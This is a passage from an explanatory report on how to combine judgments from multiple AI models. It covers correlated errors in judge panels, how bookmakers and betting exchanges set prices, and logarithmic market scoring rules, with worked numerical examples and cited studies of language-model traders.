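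Every judge on both panels is wrong half the time. Any two judges on the same panel are wrong together on one question in four, the rate expected if their errors were independent, so φ is 0 and both panels have three effective votes. But the majority is right on three questions in four for panel A and one in four for panel B.

Hossain and colleagues deliberately produced something like panel B. They reversed the reference answers on items where a group of judges with a shared bias already backed the losing response, so that those judges wrongly outvoted the rest. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the panel's decisions got worse, but the effective number estimated from the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, making the panel look more independent.

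A panel's vote can still be useful when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels online shopping data, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet their combined vote beat every individual judge. Whether a panel beats its best member depends on both how unequal its members are and how much their errors overlap.

### Would an intermediary do better?

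*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These results seem to support using an intermediary, since one that could recognise the right answer whenever any model gave it would apparently gain 14 points over the vote.

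Most of that gap is illusory, or at least unreliable. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure cannot show that the panel collectively knew the answers. The vote also did better than the comparison with Gemini suggests. It beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%.

Chen (2026) gives the general limit in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. If the models are all wrong on the same questions, and those questions make up a fraction β of the total, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. This applies to both a vote and a bookmaker who chooses among the models' answers. On one set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's pool failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the rate that their pairwise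 correlations predicted.

Getting near the limit is hard. On an easier mix of tests with 15 models, the best model scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of questions. Chen tried four programs that chose which model to trust on each question, and none reliably beat the best model. One of the four was a language model that read the question and a summary of every model's strengths, and it picked the same model every time. These programs did not read the models' answers, so an intermediary who does would have more information.

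An intermediary who sees only the votes faces a floor on its errors too. Turkmen and colleagues imagine that each model has a hidden score on each question, made up of a shared part (how hard the question is for everybody) and a private part. The model errs when its score falls too low. If every model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then even an unlimited panel with the best possible combining rule has an error rate of

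Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.55, the average they measured on medical questions, the floor is about 13%. (This ρ is usually larger than the φ between the errors themselves.) Discretion cannot lower that floor without new information.

Trading does not remove shared errors either. In Begin and colleagues' market, ten copies of one model had a correlation of 0.70 and were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of traders varied from five to forty. Risking their budgets could not give the traders knowledge that none of them had.

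Following the best judge requires knowing which judge is best. Kohli used the correct answers to identify Qwen3-32B as the best judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best on SNLI and RewardBench. Anyone with those answers could also publish a rule to use Claude for a particular task, so an open procedure can benefit from them as easily as an intermediary can. A supervisor that investigates disagreements might find new evidence, but it would have had no reason to examine the 29 MNLI items on which nine judges agreed and were wrong.

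### Choosing members whose errors differ

The most accurate models may not make the best panel if their errors overlap. Turkmen and colleagues therefore built panels one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers added the most information about the truth to the answers they already had. On the medical questions, their five-model panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Four of those five came from OpenAI, while the chosen panel had two models from OpenAI and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google.

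Choosing models only for how much their answers differ is a poor way to build a panel. A rival method that penalised models for giving similar answers soon picked some of the weakest ones, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports a similar result for systems in which one model reads the others' answers and writes a summary. Selecting the other models only for accuracy or only for diversity failed, because neither approach accounts for what the summarising model already gets right.

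Li and colleagues started with panels of their five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of how varied the panel's errors were rose by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

These gains are real but modest, and they require questions with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 such questions to estimate the overlap between models.

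### Giving members different information

Two models can disagree because they reason differently about the same material or because they have seen different material. Luo and colleagues draw this distinction in their theory of wagering, in which even copies of one model can contribute separate information if each receives a different context. The software company might, for example, give one reviewer the history of past failures and another the results of a test run.

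In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether each of 3,241 computer programs was correct, then replaced one randomly chosen judge with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. Changing one vote can reverse only 4–3 decisions, which made up 16% of the total. Accuracy on those decisions rose by 11 percentage points.

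The result is a good reason not to judge new evidence by its effect on the effective number. It is a weaker argument for panels, because the partial test run alone was right 87.6% of the time and the best single judge 87.2%, both better than the improved panel. The test run also had a built-in advantage. The full set of tests defined which programs were correct, so a partial run could never reject a correct one.

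*JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar remedy to factual claims. When judges working from memory seem likely to miss the same false statement, the system checks the claim against source documents instead of accepting their agreement.

### Checking against trusted examples

A company can use a set of questions with known answers to measure how much its judges overlap before relying on them. The set need not be huge, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items. Calculating Chen's limit requires only a count of the questions that every model misses, although measuring rare failures well takes a larger sample.

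Using such examples to pick a voting rule has so far helped little. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among four rules, giving it 100 trusted examples from each new setting. Its average gain over always using the same rule was 0.12 points, which could be chance. On eight datasets of factual claims, it chose a plain majority every time. Trusted examples may be more useful for finding a single judge to follow, since the best judge beat Kohli's panel by 6.5 points on SNLI.

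## How does a bookmaker set a price at its own risk, and is that price more accurate?

A bookmaker risks its own money on the odds it posts, because customers who think the odds are wrong can bet against them. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from sport and elections, where researchers can check prices against results.

### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet pays back per unit staked, including the stake. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.00 on the home team in a football match, 3.50 on a draw and 3.80 on the away team. A bet at 2.00 breaks even if the home team wins half the time, so those odds imply a probability of 1/2.00, or 0.500. The implied probability is 1/3.50 = 0.286 for a draw and 1/3.80 = 0.263 for an away win.

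These figures add up to 1.049. The excess over one, 0.049, is the overround, which gives the bookmaker its profit. If customers stake £50.00 on the home team, £28.57 on the draw and £26.32 on the away team, the bookmaker collects £104.89 and pays out £100 whatever the result. Dividing each figure by 1.049 gives probabilities of 0.477, 0.272 and 0.251, which sum to one.

Skipping the rescaling can change a decision. If a bookmaker offered odds of 1.30 that the software change is safe and 3.50 that it is unsafe, the raw figure for safety would be 0.769, above the company's threshold of 0.75. But the two raw figures sum to 1.055, so the rescaled probability of safety is 0.729, which is below the threshold, and the company should hold the change back.

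Rescaling is only approximate, because it assumes that the bookmaker takes the same cut from every outcome. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* reports, from 150,000 bets on football matches, that customers lose most on longshots, or unlikely outcomes. Whelan (2026), in *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets*, gives the example of England against Serbia in November 2025. Average bookmaker odds on Serbia were about 10.25, which implies a probability of 9.8%. On Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against one another, the odds were about 13.7 after commission, which implies 7.3%. Rescaling with even the largest bookmaker overround in the comparison, 8.5%, lowers the bookmakers' figure only to 9.0%. Rescaling with the exchange's overround of 1.6% lowers its figure to 7.2%. A researcher who scored the 9.0% as a forecast could easily mistake the way bookmakers price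 longshots for a bad estimate of Serbia's chances.

### Balancing the book or taking a position

A bookmaker has a balanced book when it will pay out the same amount whatever the result. To balance its book, it must predict how its customers will bet, but it doesn't need an opinion about the match. Alternatively, it can take a position by posting odds that reflect its own judgment and accepting an uneven set of bets, so that it makes or loses money depending on the result.

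According to *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (Levitt, 2004), American football bookmakers take large positions. They usually handicap the favourite instead of shortening its odds. With a handicap, or spread, of three points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the team wins by more than three. A customer on either side risks $110 to win $100.

The working-paper version, *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), sets out the arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the favourite beats the spread, *f* the share of the money on the favourite, and *v* the commission on losing bets, here 0.10. The bookmaker's expected profit per unit bet is

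(2 + *v*)(*f* + *p* − 2*pf*) − 1.

When the money is evenly split, *f* is 0.5 and the profit is *v*/2, or 5%, whatever the value of *p*. When the spread is exactly right, *p* is 0.5 and the expected profit is again 5%, but the bookmaker is gambling on each game if the money is unevenly split. With 65% of the money on the favourite, it loses 26.5% if the favourite beats the spread and gains 36.5% if the favourite doesn't.

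A bookmaker that knows its customers' habits can earn more than 5% by getting the spread slightly wrong on purpose. If customers like to bet on favourites, it can set a spread that favourites beat less than half the time and still take most of the money on them.

Levitt studied 19,770 picks that 285 people made in an online bookmaker's contest during the 2001–02 season. If the bookmaker was trying to balance its books, it did so poorly. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks fell on one side, and information as basic as which team was at home helped predict which side.

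| Type of team | Share of picks in its games | Picks that won |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting favourite | 68.2% | 47.8% |
| Home favourite | 56.1% | 49.1% |
| Visiting underdog | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| Home underdog | 31.8% | 57.7% |

The more popular a type of team was, the less often bets on it won. One season is a small sample, but favourites also beat the spread only 48.2% of the time over 21 seasons and almost 5,000 games. Levitt calculates that this shading raises the bookmaker's gross profit from 5.0% to about 6.2%, an increase of 23%.

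That increase is a calculation that assumes a team's popularity in a particular game is unrelated to whether it will beat the spread. In the contest, 50.1% of the picks won, slightly more than the 49.45% this assumption predicts. At that rate the bookmaker would have made about 4.8%, a little less than from a balanced book, although the difference could be luck. The picks also differed from ordinary bets. Contestants paid $250 to enter and competed for prizes based on their season totals, and the contest froze its spreads on Tuesday but accepted picks until Friday, so some spreads were out of date.

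The commission may affect accuracy more than the shading does. A customer who risks $110 to win $100 has to win 52.4% of the time to break even. As long as the true chance that a team beats the spread is between 47.6% and 52.4%, a better-informed customer can't profit from the bookmaker's error or penalize the bookmaker for it. A company that wanted probabilities accurate to within about one percentage point would need to hold its intermediary to a stricter standard, such as a proper scoring rule.

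Bookmakers don't always shade their odds against people who back popular teams. Forrest and Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, examined more than 3,000 available bets and found that supporters of the more popular club got better terms. Page (2009), in *Is there an optimistic bias on betting markets?*, found that British fans' optimism about their own teams did not affect the odds. Levitt notes that some illegal bookmakers in New York quoted substantially worse odds to customers who always backed the Yankees baseball team. Because these findings differ, no single adjustment will turn bookmakers' odds into their honest beliefs.

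Researchers also differ on how risky it is for a bookmaker to take positions. Levitt considers a bookmaker with 63% of the money on one side of every game, where the popular side wins 48% of the time. Such a bookmaker would lose money in fewer than one season in a hundred, because its gains and losses largely cancel over about 250 games. Strumpf (2002) describes a riskier business in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, where one large bookmaker expected to make about $1 million a year but needed $750,000 in reserve, and a year with no profit was quite likely.

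Levitt's figure depends on the games being independent. An intermediary that priced AI judgments might not have that protection, because a single blind spot could make it wrong about hundreds of software changes at once.

### How a dealer learns from bets

A price-setter can learn from the people who trade with it, even when they cost it money. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) analyses a stock-market dealer some of whose customers know more than it does. Those customers buy only when the price is too low and sell only when it is too high, so the dealer loses money to them, a loss called adverse selection. To cover it, the dealer sells at a higher price than it pays, and recovers from its uninformed customers what it loses to the informed ones.

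*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) summarises the standard version, in which competition holds the dealer's expected profit at zero in every round and a fixed fraction of the traders are informed. For example, suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the dealer initially gives the event a probability of 0.5. One customer in five knows the outcome, and the other four buy or sell at random.

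- If the event is going to happen, the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
- If it isn't, the next customer buys with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the event given that a customer wants to buy is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60.

The dealer therefore sells at $0.60, a price that allows for what the purchase reveals. By the same reasoning, it buys at $0.40. On average, one in five buyers is informed and costs the dealer 40 cents. The other four each pay 60 cents for something worth 50 cents on average, which exactly covers the loss.

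After one purchase, the dealer estimates the event's probability at 0.60, sells at $0.69 and buys at $0.50. Each purchase multiplies the odds of the event by 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. Once purchases outnumber sales by five, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%.

The dealer's method is equivalent to a vote weighted by log-odds of accuracy. Each trade counts as a vote from somebody who is right 60% of the time, and only the difference between the number of purchases and sales matters. The method also has the same weakness as that voting rule, because it treats every trade as new evidence. If ten copies of one language model all bought, the estimate would rise to 98%, even though the ten might hold barely more than one independent opinion. The dealer also has to know what fraction of its customers are informed, which no real bookmaker can observe directly.

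The bookmakers in Levitt's study adjusted much less than this dealer would. They changed the spread an average of 1.4 times in the five days before a game, and 85% of the changes were the minimum half-point. *Information and Predictability* (Reade, 2014) reports that, more recently, in-play betting and competition from exchanges have forced bookmakers to update prices constantly, even during matches.

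### Why bookmakers turn winners away

Informed customers make a dealer's prices worse for everyone else. If half of the customers in the example knew the outcome, the dealer would have to sell at $0.75 and buy at $0.25. If only one in twenty knew, the dealer could sell at $0.525 and buy at $0.475, which would attract more customers who don't know the outcome. A bookmaker therefore has a good commercial reason to exclude people who know more than it does.

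The drawback is that the dealer learns more slowly when fewer customers are informed. If the event is going to happen, the dealer needs about 25 bets on average for its estimate to reach 88% when one customer in five is informed, and about 400 when one in twenty is.

Bookmakers restrict many customers. In early 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission collected data from major online betting firms on almost 15 million accounts. SBC News (2025) reports that the firms had restricted 643,779 of them, about 4%, most commonly by limiting stakes. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* reports that almost 60% of the accounts with reduced stakes were limited to a tenth or less of what the customer wanted to bet. The Commission holds that bookmakers may act in their commercial interests and manage their liabilities.

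The law firm Wiggin notes that 46.78% of restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. Together, the published figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of the others. Most winners could therefore still bet freely, though many of them had probably been lucky.

How much information a bookmaker loses by restricting a customer depends on the kind of restriction. Closing the account loses the customer's opinion altogether. Limiting a proven winner to, say, a tenth of their usual stake may preserve much of it, because the bookmaker can still see which side they want and move its odds, while risking only a tenth as much. But the customer then has much less reason to do the research that made their opinion valuable. Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, notes that bookmakers tend to base stake limits on each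 customer's betting history.

Exchanges don't have this problem, because they earn the same commission whether the winner is skilled or lucky. In one of Whelan's examples, Jim bets £1 on Italy at odds of 4.3 and Alice takes the other side by putting up £3.30. Betfair holds the £4.30 and pays it to whichever of them is right, minus a commission that is typically 2% of the winnings.

### Bookmakers against exchanges

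If exchanges keep the customers whom bookmakers drive away, exchange prices should be more accurate. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch tested this in *Prediction accuracy of different market structures* (2010), using 5,478 matches from Europe's top football leagues. They compared eight bookmakers with the exchange Betfair on how well each source's implied probabilities fitted the results, and on whether a bettor could profit from differences between the bookmakers' odds and Betfair's.

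Betfair did better on both tests. Its probabilities fitted the results more closely than the bookmakers' did, and a bettor who bet with a bookmaker only when its odds were more generous than Betfair's would have earned above-average returns, in some cases a profit.

However, bookmakers and exchanges do not forecast independently, because a bookmaker can look at an exchange's odds before setting its own, and exchange traders can look at bookmakers' odds. A bookmaker that is nearly as accurate as the exchange might therefore forecast less well alone.

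Other comparisons give exchanges a slight edge or none. According to Whelan, a 2006 study of 799 horse races by Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams found that bookmakers' odds overstated the chances of longshots, while Betfair's average odds did not. Whelan's own data on more than 200,000 football matches also show no such bias in Betfair's average odds, though longshots became increasingly bad bets as matches went on. *Sports forecasting* (Spann and Skiera, 2009) found that Germany's state bookmaker and a market that used virtual money were about equally accurate. Reade interprets the earlier research as showing that exchanges offer better odds and accept more money, but do not necessarily forecast better.

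The newest comparisons are no more decisive. *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* (Cotti, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, compared the exchange Kalshi with the bookmaker DraftKings on 285 American football games from the 2025–26 season. Kalshi had a slightly better Brier score, but the gap largely disappeared after Cotti adjusted for differences in how the two quote odds. Oddly, both became less accurate as kick-off approached.

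*NFL 2025 Season*, an analysis on a personal website, also covers 285 games but finds the opposite ranking with a different exchange, Polymarket. A consensus of bookmakers did somewhat better than Polymarket, which was no more accurate than the sports broadcaster ESPN's own model despite more than $1 billion in trading. This result deserves less weight than one from a research paper. The analysis also compares one exchange with the combined odds of several bookmakers, which gives the bookmakers whatever advantage comes from pooling.

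An exchange price is also an imperfect measure of what people believe. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) uses 23 million sports trades on Kalshi to document two systematic errors in its prices when they are read as probabilities. A small difference in accuracy between a bookmaker and an exchange may therefore come from how each one's prices distort people's beliefs.

### Markets against forecasters with nothing to lose

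Bookmakers and exchange traders both risk money, so comparing them cannot show what that risk contributes to accuracy. A better comparison is with forecasters who lose nothing when they are wrong.

Markets have recently done well against public weather forecasts. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares Kalshi's prices with the forecasts available at the same hour. Kalshi's error was still 11% lower than the error of the National Blend of Models, a US government forecast, at that forecast's final morning update. When the two disagreed, the government forecast tended to move towards the market, and its revisions closed about four times as much of the gap as the market's did.

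This is strong evidence that the traders knew something useful, but much weaker evidence that having money at risk made them more careful. The traders had the advantage of being able to read the government forecast and add to it. A meteorologist who could see Kalshi's prices might have done as well with no money at stake.

The results for elections are similar but depend on fewer independent events. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares Kalshi and Polymarket with forecasting models based on opinion polls. Every market-based forecaster beat every poll-based model in the national race, and Kalshi also did so in the state and Senate races. But states tend to swing together, so a forecaster who is right about the national mood gets credit for it in many states.

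The markets did worse in House of Representatives districts. Kalshi ran those markets for only six days, and little money changed hands. Kalshi also had a market on which party would control the House, where betting according to the model from FiveThirtyEight, an election-forecasting site, would have gained 32 cents per dollar. That one result could easily be luck, but the district markets suggest that an exchange needs enough trading to make research worthwhile.

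Experts with no stake in their predictions are not necessarily accurate. Reade compared bookmakers and exchanges with tipsters who posted football predictions on a website, and the tipsters did worse than both. But they were volunteers and probably had less information than a professional odds-setter, so the missing stake is only one possible explanation.

Atanasov and colleagues offer a closer comparison in their geopolitical forecasting tournament. One group traded in a market, while the other took part in a prediction poll, in which people simply state probabilities and a formula combines them. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, the results for 136 questions were:

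| Forecasters | Market | Prediction poll |
|---|---|---|
| Larger crowd | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Proven forecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The poll's advantage was about 0.015 across both crowds, which could be chance (p = .13). The choice of crowd mattered about three times as much. A plain average of the proven forecasters' answers scored 15% better than the larger crowd's answers did after the full statistical treatment.

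But each trader started with $10,000 in play money, so this did not test real money either. The rewards in both groups were largely places on a leaderboard and promotion to the elite crowd. The poll also had advantages over a simple average. Its members could share information within teams, and the formula gave the best forecasters in the larger crowd about 16 times as much weight as a typical forecaster.

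The closest thing to evidence that bigger penalties improve a bookmaker's forecasts is a change over time in English football odds. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odd-setters as forecasters*, compared published odds with a detailed statistical model on nearly 10,000 matches. The odds became better forecasts over five years, and the model could not beat them. Competition between bookmakers was increasing over the same period, as Reade points out, so a bad price was costing them more. This is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but odds-setters may also have acquired better data or more practice.

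### What carries over to AI judgments

Comparing bookmakers with exchanges means comparing one price-setter with many. Anyone who posts an offer on Betfair is also a bookmaker on a small scale, who chooses a price and loses money if it is a bad one. Several studies found small differences between the two, which suggests that a single skilled intermediary can come close to an open market, at least when it can see the market's prices. These findings give no reason to think that a supervisor with a stake would beat the same supervisor without one.

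An open market of AI models would also lack much of the variety that makes a betting exchange useful. Exchange customers include people who have watched a team train, built their own statistical model or noticed an injury. Language models with similar training are less varied, so opening the market to all of them should help less unless each model gets different evidence.

AI traders might cover dull questions better than people do. People bet on what interests them, and Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) puts sport at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. Few people would research a routine software change for the chance to win a small bet. A company can have its models price every change, although the research could still be expensive.

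A harder problem to avoid is that bookmakers dislike taking bets from informed customers. Suppose an intermediary puts the probability that the change is safe at 0.70, and the model that gave 0.3 offers to bet against it. At fair odds, that model risks $30 to win $70. If it has a good record, the intermediary expects to lose and would rather refuse the bet. The company wants the bet accepted, because it most needs to hear from a reliable model that disagrees.

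Paying the intermediary by a proper scoring rule would bring their interests closer. If it listened to the dissenter and lowered its probability from 0.70 to 0.40, and the change then proved unsafe, its Brier penalty would fall from 0.49 to 0.16, so the dissenter's knowledge would now save it money. The company could also keep the betting and cover the losses itself, as the sponsor of an automated market maker does.

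## How does an automated market maker combine open entry with a capped loss?

A bookmaker can turn away better-informed customers, but an automated market maker accepts every trade, so its sponsor should expect to lose money to well-informed traders. The sponsor can afford this because the pricing formula sets a maximum loss in advance.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed this kind of market in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) to solve two problems. Ordinary betting markets fail when too few people want to bet on a question. Paying forecasters by a scoring rule works even with one forecaster, but several forecasters produce separate probabilities that somebody still has to combine. In Hanson's market, traders instead take turns changing one shared probability. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes one version, the logarithmic market scoring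 rule (LMSR), as the standard market maker for prediction markets.

### The formula, with numbers

For each possible answer *i*, the program sells a contract that pays $1 if that answer is right. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of those contracts that traders hold, and let *b* be a positive number that the sponsor chooses. The program keeps track of a cost function,

C(*q*) = *b* ln Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*),

and a trader who changes the holdings from *q* to *q*′ pays C(*q*′) − C(*q*). The price of a contract is the rate at which the cost rises as traders buy more of it, which is the derivative

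*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*).

These prices always sum to one, so they need no rescaling of the kind that bookmakers' odds do.

Suppose the software company opens a market with *b* = 100 on whether a change is safe. Before anyone trades, "safe" and "unsafe" contracts each cost $0.50, and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A model that estimates the probability of safety at 0.70 buys "safe" contracts until their price reaches $0.70, which happens when exp(*q*/100) = 7/3. It therefore buys 84.7 contracts for 100 ln(7/3 + 1) − 100 ln 2, or about $51.1.

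If the change is safe, the model collects $84.7, for a profit of $33.6. If it is unsafe, the model loses the $51.1 it paid. Using the model's own estimate of a 0.7 probability that the change is safe, its expected profit is 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or about $8.2. That would fall to $6.1 if it stopped at a price of 0.60 and $5.4 if it moved the price to 0.80, so the model does best by moving the price to its own estimate.

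This works because the market pays a proper scoring rule in disguise. Taking the logarithm of the price formula and rearranging gives C(*q*) = *q*ᵢ − *b* ln *p*ᵢ for every answer *i*. If answer *i* is right, a trader who moved its price from *p*ᵢ to *p*ᵢ′ collects *q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ and has paid C(*q*′) − C(*q*), which leaves a profit of

*b* ln *p*ᵢ′ − *b* ln *p*ᵢ.

That is *b* times the improvement in logarithmic score over the previous price. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) starts with the scoring rule, under which anyone may replace the current forecast and collect the new forecast's score if they pay the old one's score.

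The cap on the sponsor's loss follows from the same expression. Suppose a second model moves the price from 0.70 to 0.90 and the change is safe. The second model gains 100 ln(0.9/0.7), about $25. Together the two models gain 100 ln(0.9/0.5), about $59, because the intermediate price of 0.70 cancels out. The sponsor's loss therefore depends only on the opening and final prices, however many trades take place. The loss is largest when the right answer's final price is 1, where it reaches 100 ln(1/0.5), or $69.3. With *n* possible answers that start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*.

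### A subsidy, not a penalty

The sponsor loses the most when the market is confident and correct. If the two models had pushed the price to 0.90 and the change had then proved unsafe, the sponsor would have gained the roughly $161 they lost between them. This is almost the reverse of an accountable intermediary's position. The sponsor pays traders for improving on its opening price, so its loss is a subsidy for information. The loss can't make anyone judge more carefully, because the sponsor makes no judgment after choosing *b* and the opening price. The traders are the ones held accountable, each only for its own move.

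Hanson shows that a sponsor minimises its expected loss by opening the market at its own honest estimate. If the company knows that 90% of its changes are safe and opens at 0.90, it expects to lose at most $32.5, compared with $69.3 if it opens at 0.50. But its worst-case loss rises to $230, which it would owe if traders discovered that this change was unsafe.

The subsidy also gives traders a reason to participate. On an exchange, one trader's gain is another's loss. Chen and Pennock explain that perfectly rational traders with no motive but profit would never trade there, because each would suspect that anyone willing to take the other side knew something they didn't. Five models reviewing an obscure software change might well not trade for this reason. When a sponsor subsidizes the market, a model whose estimate is more accurate than the current price can expect to profit even if nobody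 else trades.

The model in the example still has to risk $51.1 to win $33.6, and a cautious trader would buy less or stay out. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports an experiment in which copies of GPT-5.2 traded on an exchange. In pilot runs, copies told to have a low tolerance for risk mostly put their money elsewhere, and the experimenter removed them. That exchange had no subsidy, but a company that tells its models to be careful might still find that they don't trade.

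### How large should *b* be?

Everything in the example scales with *b*, including what a trader can earn by being right.

| *b* | Cost of moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 | Expected gain to a trader who believes 0.70 | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.1 | $0.8 | $6.9 |
| 100 | $51.1 | $8.2 | $69.3 |
| 1,000 | $511 | $82 | $693 |

If investigating the change costs a model $5 of computing and is expected to reveal about this much, the investigation is profitable at *b* = 100 but not at *b* = 10. A small purchase also moves the price a lot when *b* is small, while a large *b* keeps the price almost fixed unless traders have a lot of money. Chen and Pennock call the choice of *b* "more art than science". They describe a variant in which *b* grows with the volume of trading. Its prices can sum to more than one, so it in effect charges a fee, like a bookmaker's overround.

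The value of *b* partly determines whether the final price reflects one copy's opinion or several. Begin and colleagues ran a market in which ten copies of one model traded, with *b* set at 100 and $100 given to each copy. A copy whose confidence exceeded the price spent a share of its money equal to the difference. Under that rule, a copy that is 95% sure and finds a price of 0.50 spends $45 and lifts the price to 0.68. With *b* at 25, the same $45 would lift it to 0.92, and with *b* at 400, only to 0.55. Begin and colleagues leave tests of other values to future work.

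### Who trades last, and who waits

Suppose the five models that reviewed the software change each had plenty of money, traded once, and ignored the others' trades. If they traded in the order 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the final price would be 0.3 and the company would hold the change back. In the opposite order, the final price would be 0.9 and the change would ship. The market maker does not pool the judgments itself, so in the first order, pooling depends on the last model considering why the price was already 0.7 and revising its estimate if the others probably had good reasons.

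Traders who can come back later must also choose when to reveal what they know. Chen and Pennock report that the best time depends on how the traders' information is related. For example, suppose two models each run a separate test of the same change. Each test is right 80% of the time, and safe and unsafe changes are equally common. With *b* = 100, a model whose test indicates that the change is safe expects to make $19.3 if it trades first and $12.6 if it lets the other trade first. It does better by trading first because the two tests provide much of the same information.

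Now suppose the change is safe only if two unrelated components both work, each with a 50% chance of working, and each model has checked one of them. The opening price is 0.25. A model that finds its component working can immediately move the price to 0.50, for an expected profit of $14.4. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that the other model will find a fault, leaving nothing to gain, and a 50% chance that the other model will raise the price to 0.50, after which the first can move it to 1 for a profit of $69.3. Waiting therefore earns an average of $34.7, assuming the other model trades honestly and doesn't treat the first model's delay as evidence.

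Chen and Pennock survey theory that generalises both cases. When traders' signals are independent given the truth, as with the two tests, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. When the signals are unconditionally independent, as with the two components, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium pools all the information in a finite number of trades. A trader may even push the price the wrong way to profit later from correcting the errors of those it misled.

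A simple defence for a company running its own models is to let each model trade only once, in a fixed order. A risk-neutral trader with a single turn can do no better than move the price to its true belief, but early traders cannot respond to what later ones reveal. Another remedy is to reduce *b* over time, so that traders earn less from information they hold back. According to Chen and Pennock, Jain and Sami found in laboratory experiments with people that markets pooled information better when the order was fixed than when traders chose when to trade.

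### Can language models read a price?

Galanis gave three AI traders £1,000 each and had them trade on four puzzles through an LMSR with *b* = 100. Each puzzle had three yes-or-no clues, and the traders' clues together always settled the question. The main experiment, in January 2026, used eight models in twelve teams. In April, Galanis added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth.

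| Puzzle | Contract pays if | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two clues are "yes" | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are "yes" (one is "no") | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are "yes" (and they are) | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are "yes" (all three are) | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the first three puzzles, each trader sees one clue. In the very hard one, each trader sees two clues and is missing a different third one. Every trader sees two "yes" clues and gives the contract an even chance of paying out. If the first two traders leave the price at 0.50, the third can infer from this that its own missing clue must also be "yes", and that the contract is worthless. Galanis notes that people in similar experiments also struggle beyond about two steps of reasoning about one another.

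The April models failed more safely on the very hard puzzle. About two-thirds of their markets ended near 0.50, and 10% ended confidently wrong, compared with 30% for all the January teams. The software company ships a change only if the price is above 0.75, so a price near 0.50 would at least hold the change back.

The January traders also lost money, about £46 each on average, in markets where perfect play would have earned them £25. The sponsor, who was supposed to be paying for information, made money instead. On average the first trader lost £58, the second lost £100 and the third made £20. In theory, all three should profit, and the third should profit most because it has seen the others trade.

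These models held information back, but without any clear plan. Their public comments were about half as long as their private reasoning, and telling them to maximise profit over the whole market made no detectable difference to accuracy. They revealed their clues more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when one of the experiment's markets might end. They did this in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where the trader had another turn left, and the first two traders did not reveal theirs more often on their own last turns. Waiting for a better moment to reveal information is therefore probably a smaller problem with these models than the theory suggests, but it could return with models that plan better.

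### Haggling

Trading on an exchange is harder than trading with an LMSR, because a trader needs someone else to accept the other side of each trade. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle this by repeating a classic 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with models in place of people. They used a double auction, the system most stock exchanges use, in which buyers and sellers both post offers.

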